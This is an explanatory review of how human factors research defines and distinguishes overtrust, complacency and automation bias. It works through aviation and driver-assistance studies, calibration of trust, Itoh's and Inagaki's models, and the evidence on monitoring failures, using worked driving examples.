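# Overtrust in automation and how it differs from complacency and automation bias

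## Trust, reliance and three ways they go wrong

Overtrust, complacency and automation bias are three ways people fail when they work with automated systems. Overtrust is an attitude, the belief that a system can do more than it can. Complacency is checking the system too little. Automation bias is a way of reaching a decision, in which a person follows the system even when better information points the other way. Many authors use the terms interchangeably, and all three failures can occur in a single accident. The terms come from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, and much of the early evidence comes from aviation.

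### Automation, trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This covers both an autopilot, which controls a process, and a spell-checker, which only picks out words for a writer to look at. A car's navigation system is somewhere in between, since it selects roads from a stored map, works out a route and chooses the next turn, but the driver steers.

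Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose if the agent fails. Trust is relevant only when someone depends on the agent. For example, a driver who knows the way home by heart does not need to trust the navigation system, even if it is running.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. Their 1995 definition was the most widely used when Lee and See wrote. Some authors instead equate trust with the resulting behaviour. Lee and See separate these concepts using a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. For example, a driver believes that the map is recent, so he trusts the navigation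 system, intends to follow the route, and then makes the turn. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, whether that means letting the system do the work, acting on its output, or taking the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well.

The distinction between trust and reliance matters because other factors also affect whether people rely on automation. A driver may trust the navigation system completely but not use it because typing in the address would take longer than the trip. Another may distrust it but follow it anyway because heavy traffic leaves no time to read the signs. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation among these factors, and conclude that trust guides reliance without completely determining it.

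*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment by Lee and Moray that shows how hard it is to infer trust from reliance. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically, and switch whenever they liked. One subsystem failed from time to time. An earlier theory predicted that trust would drop sharply after a failure and recover slowly, so one would expect participants to switch. They rarely did, and mostly kept each subsystem on the setting they had chosen for the rest of the session. Perhaps their trust survived the failures, or perhaps it fell and they kept the same settings out of habit. The subsystem also failed under manual control, so staying with a setting was not obviously a mistake. Lee and Moray also gave participants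 a questionnaire about trust, because the switching record alone was not enough to tell which explanation was right.

*Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (2018) calls trust and reliance "fundamentally different", but then treats reliance as the behavioural manifestation of trust. An observer could then infer a driver's trust from the driver's behaviour. That inference is unsafe on Lee and See's view, because the same behaviour may come from haste.

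### Misuse and disuse

People can rely on automation too much or too little. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls these failures misuse and disuse, terms that much later work adopted. Misuse, or overreliance, is relying on a system more than its capability in the situation warrants. Disuse is neglecting or underusing a system that would have helped. The paper also uses the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for how people will then perform.

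Lee and See use "misuse" for cases where people inadvertently violate the critical assumptions behind a system. In one of their examples, pilots failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320. In another, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefit of them.

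Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse largely to false alarms, which they trace to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose the condition is present in one check out of a thousand, and an alarm always catches it but also sounds in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. In a thousand checks there will be one true alarm and about ten false ones. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven, but ignoring the one true alarm may lead to disaster.

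Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse and disuse by comparison with what a rational decision maker would do. Relying on an aid is misuse if ignoring it would bring larger gains or smaller losses. Disuse is the reverse, ignoring an aid when relying on it would bring the better result. They tried to measure both by showing participants about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and asking whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Before participants answered, an automated detector displayed its own verdict, which was correct 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time depending on the group. The participants' error rate was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues took the first figure as misuse and the second as disuse, and concluded that people were more prone to misuse.

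This does not quite follow. Anyone who gives weight to a detector will err more often when it is wrong and less often when it is right. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time unaided might have the 90 per cent detector. If they have no way of knowing when to doubt it, their best policy is to agree with it on every photograph, and by this measure they would show total misuse and no disuse. The figures do show that the detector's verdict swayed people, but judging whether it swayed them too much requires a comparison with the best policy open to them.

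The companion experiments provide stronger evidence. Participants saw the detector's decision only after making their own. At the end, they could earn fifty cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials, and they had to choose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count. Even among those who had learned that the detector had performed far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own. This is disuse, since the choice could be expected to cost them money. When Dzindolet and colleagues asked for reasons in one of these experiments, 23 per cent of participants wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves. People's stated reasons are weak evidence about causes, but it is suggestive that most did not mention trust.

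### Two research settings

Parasuraman and Riley say that overreliance can result in "failures of monitoring or decision biases", and each has its own line of research.

Monitoring failures arise where a person supervises a process that a machine runs. The standard example is a pilot using autopilot, and another is an officer on a ship's bridge. The machine often runs for hours without a fault while the person watches the instruments, ready to take over if something goes wrong. When something does go wrong, the person may not notice. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, researchers who found misuse in such tasks called it complacency.

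Decision biases arise when a person makes a decision with advice from a machine. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, studied breast screening, where a clinician examines X-ray images and decides whether to recall a woman for further tests. Software marks areas of the image that may be cancerous. Its designers intended the marks only to draw attention to places the clinician might overlook, and the clinician can see the whole image. The danger is that the clinician will rely on the marks, or their absence, instead of judging the image. The psychologists Mosier and Skitka coined the term automation bias for this in 1996.

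Researchers had typically considered complacency and automation bias separately, as Parasuraman and Manzey observe at the start of their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). But the settings in which the two occur overlap. In a laboratory task Skitka describes in *Automation*, students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges, and an automated aid prompted them when a gauge went into its red zone. They were supervising instruments and receiving advice at once, so the setting alone does not determine which failure has occurred.

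### Omission and commission errors

A driver in an unfamiliar town is using a navigation system with a two-year-old map. Since the map was made, the town has lowered the speed limit on one street, made another one-way, and put up signs for both changes.

On the first street the system gives no warning, and the driver passes the new sign at the old speed. This is an omission error, which Skitka defines as overlooking a problem because the automated aid has missed it. A few minutes later the system gives an instruction to turn right into the one-way street, and the driver turns. This is a commission error, in which a person follows an automated directive or warning that is wrong. Skitka's definition covers both a driver who turns without checking for a sign and one who turns despite what the sign shows.

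By definition, an omission error must happen because of the automation, so a missed speed limit sign counts as one only if the driver would have seen it without the navigation system. In a single case this is usually a guess, since tired drivers also miss signs in cars that have no navigation system. Experimenters can test this better by comparing people who have the aid with people who do not.

Both kinds of error also require the system to be wrong. If the town had changed nothing, the same driver with the same habits would have made no error. A count of errors therefore includes only the times when a habit coincided with a fault, and a person can rely far too heavily on a good system for years without making either kind of error.

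Meyer, as Alberdi and colleagues report, uses "compliance" for acting on a warning and "reliance" for taking no action because the system indicates that nothing is wrong. Undue compliance then leads to commission errors, and undue reliance to omission errors. The distinction is useful, but it defines "reliance" much more narrowly than Lee and See do. For them, the driver who obeys the instruction to turn is also relying on the system.

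### Overtrust, complacency and automation bias

The same driver can illustrate the three main terms. If the driver believes the map is complete and up to date, this is overtrust, which is trust that exceeds what the system can do. If the driver no longer looks at road signs, this is complacency, which is monitoring or checking an automated system less than a justified standard requires, so that its failures can go unnoticed. If the driver follows the system's instruction to turn into the one-way street although the sign is in view, this is automation bias, which is using a system's output, or its silence, as a substitute for seeking and weighing other information.

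The belief can lead to the neglect, and the neglect to the wrong turn, but they don't always occur together. A driver may believe that the map is perfect and still read the signs out of habit. Another may know that the map is old but stop reading the signs because a lorry in the next lane takes all their attention.

These definitions are not universal. Alberdi and colleagues found that "automation bias", "complacency", "over-reliance", "automation dependence" and "confirmation bias" were all used as labels for the undesired effects of computer support, and that there was no general agreement on what complacency is. Authors often explain one term using another. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls automation complacency "a form of overtrust", but two sentences later it describes complacency as a result of overtrust. *Human Factors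 Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) says that complacency may occur "due to automation bias". It also cites maritime research that identifies overreliance as a leading cause of complacency, whereas the literature that Alberdi and colleagues review treats complacency as a cause of overreliance. *In Automation We Trust* (2020) describes automation bias as the tendency to "under- or over-rely" on automation. One of its examples is the captain of the *Costa Concordia*, who departed from the course that the automation had set. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, that would be disuse, the opposite of overreliance.

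*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that definitions across several disciplines agree that overreliance "emerges from misaligned trust or expectations". If that is part of the definition, no experiment could find overreliance without misplaced trust. Yet in the breast screening study, Alberdi and colleagues found effects of automation bias that could coexist with clinicians' reported mistrust of the software. Anyone who hopes to prevent such errors by correcting people's beliefs about a system needs to know whether those beliefs caused the errors.

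The suggestion that some of these failures are "active" and others "passive" raises a similar difficulty, because automation bias can also involve doing nothing. The driver who turns the wheel has acted, but the driver who passes the speed limit sign because no warning came has done nothing, and neither has the driver who stops looking at signs. Automation bias includes relying on the absence of a warning, as the second driver does. Before asking whether overtrust causes the other two, one has to settle whether each of the three terms refers to an attitude, a behaviour or a way of deciding, and what "active" and "passive" mean when applied to it.

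## Overtrust: trust that exceeds what the system can do

Of the three terms, overtrust refers most clearly to an attitude, but the attitude alone does not show whether a person trusts too much. If one driver is certain that the car's brakes will work and another is equally certain that a ten-year-old map is correct, only the second trusts too much, because the brakes are sound and the map is out of date. Definitions of overtrust therefore compare a person's trust with something outside the person, but they differ over what that should be.

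### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the correspondence between trust and capability, an idea they credit to Muir (1987) and to later work by Lee and Moray. Their diagram plots trust on the vertical axis against capability on the horizontal axis, with a diagonal line where the two match. Overtrust lies above the line, and distrust, where trust falls short of capability, lies below it.

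This sense of "distrust" is narrower than the everyday one. Someone who expects nothing of an aid that never works is well calibrated, and so does not distrust it by this definition. Overtrust and distrust parallel misuse and disuse, but misuse and disuse are failures of reliance, and Lee and See write only that overtrust may lead to misuse.

Calibration concerns the level of trust. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and it is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode according to what it can do, and with low functional specificity, the person has one level of trust for the whole system. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the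 system's capability from moment to moment as conditions change, and with low temporal specificity, it follows only long-term changes.

Suppose a car has a camera that shows the driver whether a pedestrian is ahead, and it is right 90 per cent of the time by day and 60 per cent at night. Four drivers have different expectations of it.

| Driver | Expects by day | Expects at night | Compared with the camera's 90 and 60 per cent |
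|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | Correct by day, 30 points too high at night |
| B | 75% | 75% | 15 points too low by day, 15 too high at night |
| C | 80% | 70% | 10 points too low by day, 10 too high at night |
| D | 100% | 70% | 10 points too high by day and at night |

Driver A's trust in the camera is perfectly calibrated until it gets dark. The camera then becomes less capable, but A trusts it as much as before, so A now overtrusts it. In a hundred judgements at night, A expects the camera to make ten mistakes, and it makes forty. A's trust lacks temporal specificity because it doesn't change when the camera's capability does.

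Driver B also wrongly expects the camera to perform equally well at all hours. If half the camera's judgements are at night, its overall accuracy is 75 per cent, which matches B's expectation, but B distrusts the camera on every daytime drive and overtrusts it on every night-time one. Driver C knows that the camera is worse at night, but lowers expectations by only 10 points when capability drops by 30, which is poor resolution. Driver D lowers them by the full 30 points and so has good resolution, but overtrusts the camera both day and night.

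Functional specificity would matter if the camera also read speed limit signs almost perfectly. A driver who saw it get every sign right and concluded that the camera as a whole was excellent would probably overtrust it with pedestrians.

People seem to differ in how closely their trust follows a system's capability. Lee and See cite studies in which some participants' trust changed substantially as the automation's capability changed, while others' changed relatively little. They suggest, only as a possibility to investigate, that people who are inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to capability.

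Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, report a consensus that well-calibrated trust is highly desirable, though their title disputes it. They describe appropriate calibration as a learned match, in which people come to "mirror the perceived dynamics of trustworthiness". Perceived trustworthiness can differ from what the system can do. If driver A has only driven by day, A has seen a camera that is right 90 per cent of the time and expects the same at night. On Lee and See's definition, A still overtrusts the camera on the first night drive, however reasonable the expectation was, because they compare trust with the system's capability rather than with the person's evidence.

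### Rival definitions

Some definitions seem to take evidence into account. *The perils of Pollyanna*, which is about trust in organisations and other people, defines over-trust as trust that "exceeds that which is warranted given the conditions". If "warranted" means justified by the evidence, driver A does not overtrust the camera on that first night. Someone who trusts an excellent camera only because the salesman was charming does overtrust it, even though their trust matches what the camera can do. Lee and See's definition implies the opposite in both cases.

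Another approach defines overtrust by risk. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2018 definition by Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, in which a person overtrusts a robot by misunderstanding the risk of an action. The person underestimates the chance that the robot will make a mistake, the loss if it does, or both. *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust* (2018) also describes trust in terms of risk, and uses a risk equation to break overtrust into the factors that influence it.

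The simplest equation of this kind multiplies the chance of a mistake by the loss it would cause. Suppose a parking sensor misses one obstacle in ten, and the driver knows this. The driver thinks hitting an obstacle would cost £100 for a scratched bumper, but it would cost £1,000 because there are expensive electronics behind the bumper. The driver therefore puts the expected loss at £10 per obstacle when it is £100. This is overtrust on the risk definition, but arguably not on Lee and See's, because the driver knows exactly how good the sensor is.

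This driver arguably has the right amount of trust, because Lee and See compare trust with the system's capability, and the price of a bumper is not part of what the sensor can do. However, Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability, and this driver underestimates their own vulnerability. One could therefore say that someone who doesn't know what is at stake can't have the right amount of trust.

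The definitions can also disagree the other way round. A second driver believes that the sensor misses one obstacle in twenty, which is too low, and that each collision costs £2,000, which is too high. The two mistakes cancel out, so the driver correctly expects to lose £100 per obstacle. Lee and See would call this overtrust, because the driver thinks the sensor is better than it is. It does not seem to be overtrust on the risk definition, because the driver has not misunderstood the overall risk.

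These cases call for different remedies. Telling the second driver how often the sensor fails would correct the mistaken belief, but the first driver already knows this and needs to know how much repairs cost. Both kinds of mistake seem possible with powered exoskeletons for children, which Wagner and his co-authors discussed. According to Aroyo and colleagues, Wagner's team argued that children may overlook the device's limits and that parents may be too emotionally invested to assess the risks properly.

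Aroyo and colleagues describe an online workshop in 2020 where 25 people from fields including law, philosophy and robotics tried to agree on a definition of overtrust. The participants found it hard to specify necessary and sufficient conditions, but agreed that the term refers to situations where a system's "expected performance exceeds its actual constraints". This is close to Lee and See's definition, with expectation in place of attitude. It leaves out the loss, so the driver who knows the parking sensor's error rate would not count as overtrusting it.

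A more serious difference is that the participants also considered reliance "paramount" to the definition. If overtrust requires reliance, a person who wrongly believes that a new car can drive itself does not overtrust it until they rely on it to do so. Borenstein and colleagues similarly describe overtrust in terms of what people do, such as accepting a risk because they expect a robot to perform a function that it cannot. Aroyo and colleagues give overtrust "a more active meaning" than complacency, but by this they mean assuming that the system is more capable than it is, which a person can do without relying on it.

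### Itoh's model of trust

In *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems*, Itoh objects that Lee and See discuss calibration without considering the different dimensions of trust. He proposes a model in which a person can trust a system too much in three ways.

The model lists every situation in which the designers intend the system to work. Each situation has some probability of occurring, and the system has some probability of carrying out its function in that situation. Multiplying these two probabilities for each situation and adding the results gives the system's overall trustworthiness.

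Itoh's example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The system can brake at up to 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. In half of the situations on the list, 0.05 g is enough. In 30 per cent the car needs up to 0.15 g, and in the remaining 20 per cent up to 0.25 g. The system always succeeds in the first two groups but fails one time in ten in the last, so its trustworthiness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. Situations that need more than 0.25 g do not affect this figure, because they are outside the system's scope.

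A person's trust is a sum of the same form, but it covers the situations in which that person thinks the system may work, and it uses the person's own estimates of the probabilities. Suppose a driver thinks the cruise control can brake at up to about 0.2 g and has never seen it fail within that limit. The driver's trust is 1.0, higher than the system's trustworthiness of 0.98, but Itoh says this is not overtrust. The driver underestimates how hard the system can brake, and is right to expect success up to 0.2 g as long as all the failures happen above it. The two totals cannot be compared directly because they cover different sets of situations.

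Itoh therefore regards trust as excessive if it meets at least one of these conditions:

1. In some situation that the system is designed for, the person thinks success is more likely than it is.
2. The person expects the system to work in situations that it is not designed for.
3. The person is mistaken about what the system's function is.

A driver who expects the cruise control to prevent a crash that would take more than 0.25 g of braking to avoid meets the second condition. One who expects it to brake for a stopped queue of traffic meets the third, because conventional systems of the time ignored stationary objects. They did so because their laser radar could not distinguish the reflectors on a stopped car from those on a guardrail, and they would have braked for both. Itoh thinks the first condition should not arise with a properly designed system, and that the main remedy when it does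 is to make the system more reliable.

Driver A, who expects the pedestrian camera to be right 90 per cent of the time at night, meets the first condition if the manufacturer designed the camera for use at all hours, and the second if it designed the camera only for daylight. In the second case, the camera's trustworthiness is 0.9 instead of an average over day and night. A manufacturer could therefore improve a system's score just by shortening the list of situations. The driver's mistake still shows up in the model, but the trustworthiness figure is of little use to anyone who does not know what is on the list.

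Itoh then looked for overtrust in a driving simulator. Twelve drivers used adaptive cruise control in sessions on four days, with instructions to use it as much as possible. They knew its braking was limited but not what the limit was, and Itoh told them nothing about how it would respond to stopped vehicles. Every drive ended at the back of a traffic jam. In most drives, the vehicle in front slowed down at 0.1 or 0.2 g, which the system could handle until the final stop. In seven drives per person, the vehicle in front slowed down at 0.35 g, and the driver had to intervene to avoid a crash.

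Three drivers each crashed once in these harder drives. A fourth crashed on the last drive, in which the vehicle in front changed lanes just before a stationary queue. This driver said afterwards that they had expected the system to slow the car somewhat, but it would never brake for a stopped vehicle. Video showed that all four drivers were looking ahead when they crashed and that none was drowsy or distracted.

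This is useful evidence that people can trust a system too much without a lapse in vigilance. Itoh separates overtrust from complacency because even a vigilant person may misunderstand what a system can do. But looking ahead doesn't fully establish vigilance, since a driver could watch the road the whole time without checking whether the car was braking hard enough.

The drivers who crashed in the harder drives had also tended to brake later in the easier ones. Itoh suggests that trust spreads from situations where people have seen a system succeed to more difficult ones where they have not, and calls this a ripple effect. He compares it to a supervisor giving a subordinate a harder task after an easy one goes well. This makes sense with people, because their skills develop, but the cruise control's braking limit stays the same however often it succeeds.

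The ripple effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. One of Itoh's statistical tests treated more than 400 braking times from only ten drivers as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The instruction to use the system as much as possible could also have led drivers to brake late whether or not they trusted it. A real system might alert the driver when it reaches its maximum braking, but the simulated one did not, so Itoh leaves open whether the same overtrust occurs on real roads.

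### Overtrust and overreliance

In the simulator, Itoh had to infer trust mainly from when people braked. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, separates trust from reliance more sharply. He defines overtrust as an incorrect diagnosis, in which a driver concludes that a system is trustworthy when it is not. Overreliance is an incorrect choice of action, in which the driver decides to rely on the system because of that overtrust. He described each along two axes, and he and Itoh later added a third to both.

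For overtrust, one axis is the dimension of trust that the driver overrates. Lee and Moray had distinguished four: foundation, performance, process and purpose. Inagaki (2016), in *Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving*, gives an example of each:

- **Foundation** is conformity to natural laws and the social order. A driver assumes that adaptive cruise control obeys traffic rules, but it follows the vehicle in front into a crowded intersection and leaves the car stuck in the middle.
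- **Performance** is consistent and desirable behaviour. An automatic steering system has always worked, so the driver expects it to work everywhere. It loses track of the lane markings at an intersection and steers the car into the oncoming lane.
- **Process** is how the system works. A driver does not know how the steering system follows the lane, and thinks that this does not matter. Another vehicle cuts in, the system loses the markings and the steering becomes unstable.
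- **Purpose** is the intention behind the system. A vehicle seems to be cutting in and the cruise control does not slow down. The driver cannot see why, but assumes that it must have a good reason.

In 2011 Inagaki had left out foundation, on the grounds that driver assistance systems usually satisfy it. The car in the intersection shows why one might include it, since a system can operate within the laws of physics and still break traffic rules.

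The next axis is how often the driver gets to observe the system. Drivers can watch adaptive cruise control work every day, which helps them form an accurate picture of how it behaves, but it can also lead them to trust the system in a new situation that looks familiar but differs in some important way. Most drivers will rarely if ever see an emergency braking system work, and may know only what the dealer told them. Inagaki and Itoh added one axis, the target object, meaning what the driver trusts. For example, a driver might overtrust a car's steering but not its brakes. Lee and See's concept of functional specificity covers this kind of difference.

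The axes for overreliance concern the decision to act. One is the benefit the driver expects. For example, a driver who leaves speed control to the cruise control can stretch their legs or concentrate on finding the way. Another is the time available to intervene. Drivers can usually override the cruise control if it does something unexpected, but an emergency braking system acts within a few seconds, which is too little time to notice a problem, decide what to do and take over. The added axis is the type of action the driver selects.

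Inagaki used these distinctions to question an argument made by Japanese regulators, who were concerned that if a car performed every safety action automatically, drivers would become overly reliant on it and stop paying attention to the traffic. Partly for this reason, emergency braking systems in Japan were then designed to reduce the damage from a collision rather than prevent it. Inagaki thought the regulators moved too quickly from overtrust to overreliance. Even if a driver trusted the brakes too much, he argued, relying on them would free up only a few seconds, and there would be no time to correct a mistake. He doubted that anyone would risk their life to turn their attention to something else for so short a time.

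This argument is not convincing as it stands. A driver who relies on emergency braking can benefit long before any emergency, for example by reading messages throughout the journey in the belief that the car will stop if necessary. The appeal to the risk of death also assumes that the driver recognises the risk, and someone who overtrusts the brakes may not. Inagaki was more cautious in an earlier paper (2010, in *Safety and Peace of Mind in Human-Machine Collaborations*), where he says that the question needs careful study and that overtrust would probably be less frequent in emergency systems than in everyday ones.

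Separating diagnosis from action is valuable even if this application of it fails. In the 2010 paper, Inagaki points out that people often talk as though relying on a system were itself a fault. He argues that relying on a system that deserves trust is reasonable and a legitimate way to reduce workload. Reliance needs correcting when the system does not deserve that trust.

However, his definition causes trouble by making overtrust part of what overreliance means. By that definition, a driver who distrusts a navigation system but follows it for lack of time to read the signs could never count as overrelying on it.

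### Overtrust as a separate failure

Together these accounts give a reason to treat overtrust as a failure in its own right. Overtrust is a relation between what a person believes a system can do and what it can actually do, so it can appear or disappear when only the system changes. If a software update made the pedestrian camera as accurate at night as by day, driver A would stop overtrusting it without learning anything.

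Attempts to reduce overtrust can go too far and produce its opposite, distrust. For example, a general warning that the camera makes mistakes might make driver A distrust it by day, when A's expectations are correct. Having an opposite does not by itself distinguish overtrust from complacency, since people can also check a system more than they need to. But it does mean that the aim is to make trust accurate, not as low as possible.

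Finally, overtrust can exist before anyone has acted or made an error. A new car owner might wrongly believe that the car's cruise control will brake for a stopped queue. They have not failed to check anything or followed bad advice, but a few questions about what the car can do would reveal the mistake, so it can be corrected before it contributes to an accident. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review for the British government, reports that drivers had a limited understanding of such systems and overestimated their abilities.

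Anyone who makes reliance part of the definition, as the participants in the 2020 workshop seem to have done, could not accept this last point. For Lee and See, trust involves depending on the system, so someone who admires the car but will never ride in it holds a false belief about it but does not overtrust it. The new owner is a clearer case of overtrust because they are about to depend on the car.

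A more basic objection is that a system's capability has no single value to compare trust with. The pedestrian camera is right 90 per cent of the time by day and 60 per cent at night, and it may do worse in rain or when the pedestrian is a child. Its average accuracy would depend on how often the driver meets each condition, so one driver could overtrust the camera while another with the same camera and the same expectations does not, just because the first works night shifts.

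One reply is to ask a more specific question, such as whether a person trusts the camera too much to detect pedestrians at night, rather than whether they trust it too much in general. Driver A does trust it too much at night, and we can say so without knowing how often A drives then. Itoh's first condition is similarly specific because it compares the person's estimate with the true probability in a particular situation.

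The reply works only if there is a limit to how finely situations are divided. On any single occasion the camera is either right or wrong. If each occasion counted as a separate situation, everyone who trusted the camera when it happened to be wrong would be overtrusting it, and the term would mean no more than bad luck. A sensible limit is to separate situations only by differences that people could learn to recognise. Drivers can tell day from night and adjust their trust accordingly, but they can't adjust it for a random sensor fault.

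Overtrust is also hard to measure, because trust and capability have to be put on the same scale. If a driver rates their trust in the camera as six out of seven, researchers cannot tell how often the driver expects it to be right, and so cannot tell whether the driver overtrusts it. They can instead ask for an expected success rate and compare it with the real one. But Lee and See treat such an expectation as a belief, which is only the basis of trust. Two drivers who both expect the camera to miss four in ten pedestrians at night may still differ in how comfortable they are depending on it.

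## Complacency: checking an automated system too little

Complacency appears only when people use a system, because it concerns how much they check it, whereas overtrust can exist before anyone has used the system. Aviation specialists took up the word "complacency" in the 1970s, before it had this meaning, and kept some of its ordinary sense of smugness.

### From a state of mind to a shortfall in checking

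NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential incident reports from pilots and controllers. In 1976 it defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. In 1981 the human factors researcher Earl Wiener called it a psychological state marked by a low index of suspicion.

Both definitions describe a state of mind, and NASA's "unjustified assumption" is close to overtrust. Neither specifies how much checking is too little, or makes clear whether a self-satisfied pilot who still reads every instrument is complacent.

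SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation safety reference work, lists other definitions from the literature, including overconfidence, "confidence plus contentment" and loss of situation awareness (a person's understanding of what is happening around them). An investigator cannot identify any of these from flight recorder data. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, quotes a passage that it credits to Wiener's 1981 paper and that lists experience, training and knowledge as contributors to complacency. On that view, an investigator could cite a captain's twenty years of safe flying as evidence of complacency.

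Later researchers defined complacency more in terms of behaviour. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, identify three features common to definitions in the research literature: a person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than some standard or optimum requires, and performance observably suffers as a result. Usually this is because the person misses a malfunction or reacts to it late.

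Wickens's *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* lists the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet in the Florida Everglades among the origins of this research. The crew had left the autopilot to hold the plane's altitude while they tried to find out why a landing gear light had not come on. The autopilot stopped holding altitude, and nobody noticed the slow descent in time. The accident has all three elements: the crew were supposed to be monitoring the autopilot, nobody watched the altimeter as closely as they should have, and the plane crashed.

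The third feature makes complacency partly a matter of luck, as omission and commission errors are, because the same habits count as complacency only if the system happens to be wrong. This feature is useful in the laboratory, where experimenters need a result they can measure, but it would rule out finding complacency before it did any harm. It is better to define complacency as checking too little, and to treat missed failures as a possible consequence.

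### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided what they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people took part in two experiments with a flight simulation on a personal computer, in four half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, they had to keep a moving target centred by hand, manage the fuel in a set of tanks, and supervise an automated routine that monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions, all at the same time. If the routine missed a malfunction, the participant was supposed to notice and respond.

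The routine's reliability was constant for some participants. It caught either 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) or 9 of every 16 (56.25 per cent). For the others, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

Participants whose routine varied caught 82 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine was constant caught only 33 per cent. The difference emerged after about twenty minutes of using the automation.

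In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to supervise, and they caught almost every failure whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So the gauges were not too hard to read, and participants understood what to look for. Boredom is also a poor explanation for the failures missed in the first experiment, since people with nothing else to do should have been more bored. Participants seem to have missed them because the other two tasks needed constant attention and the automated one did not appear to.

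It is less clear why varying the reliability helped. People may settle on how much attention a constant routine needs and then stop reconsidering, whereas one that gets worse every twenty minutes gives them repeated reasons to look again. A high opinion of the constant routine probably doesn't explain the result, because the 33 per cent figure covers both constant levels, and at the lower one the routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions.

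The experiment measured detection but did not record how often participants looked at the gauges. The claim that they checked too little is therefore an inference from what they missed, and that inference later became the main point of dispute.

### Rare failures and eye movements

Real automation is far more reliable than the routine in this experiment, which missed one problem in eight. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore tested people with a routine that failed only once in a half-hour session, in either the first ten minutes or the last ten. Most participants noticed the failure when they had a single simple task, but only about half did when they had the other flight tasks as well. Fewer noticed the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early.

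This suggests the problem is worse in real systems, but one failure per person provides very little data about each individual. Someone who misses it may have been checking too rarely, or may have looked away at the wrong moment.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) came closer to measuring the checking itself. They studied experienced air traffic controllers who had to spot aircraft on conflicting paths, sometimes with an automated aid that predicted conflicts. When the aid failed to point out a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect it than when they had no aid. Eye-movement recordings showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than they did when working without the aid.

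This is much better evidence of reduced monitoring than a missed failure alone, and it shows that the effect isn't confined to students in a laboratory. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from their review that complacency occurs in both novices and experts, that simple practice does not overcome it, and that it arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

Duley and colleagues (1997) tested whether people would catch failures if the gauges were placed where they were already looking. Using the 1993 tasks, they superimposed the engine gauges on the display that participants watched to track the target. Participants still missed failures. Apparently they could look at a gauge without taking in what it showed, which also happens with decision aids.

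Wickens describes complacency as looking less at the process that the automation supports, and adds that people look less as the automation does more. This fits the controllers but not Duley's participants, who had no need to look away. If checking means taking in information, eye movements can overstate how much a person checks. Infrequent glances at a display are therefore good evidence that someone was not checking it, but frequent glances are weaker evidence that they were.

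### How much checking is enough?

Complacency means monitoring a system less than the optimum, so even a perfect record of someone's attention would not show that they were complacent without that standard to compare it to. This was Moray and Inagaki's (2000) central objection to the earlier experiments. Someone who monitors optimally will still miss some failures, because nobody can watch everything at once. A missed failure therefore shows complacency only if the person was also monitoring less than the optimum.

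They distinguished three kinds of monitoring. An operator who checks a system less often than is optimal is complacent, one who checks it more often is sceptical, and one who checks it exactly as often as is optimal is "eutactic", from Greek words for good order. Scepticism can also be risky, because every unnecessary look at one gauge takes time from the others.

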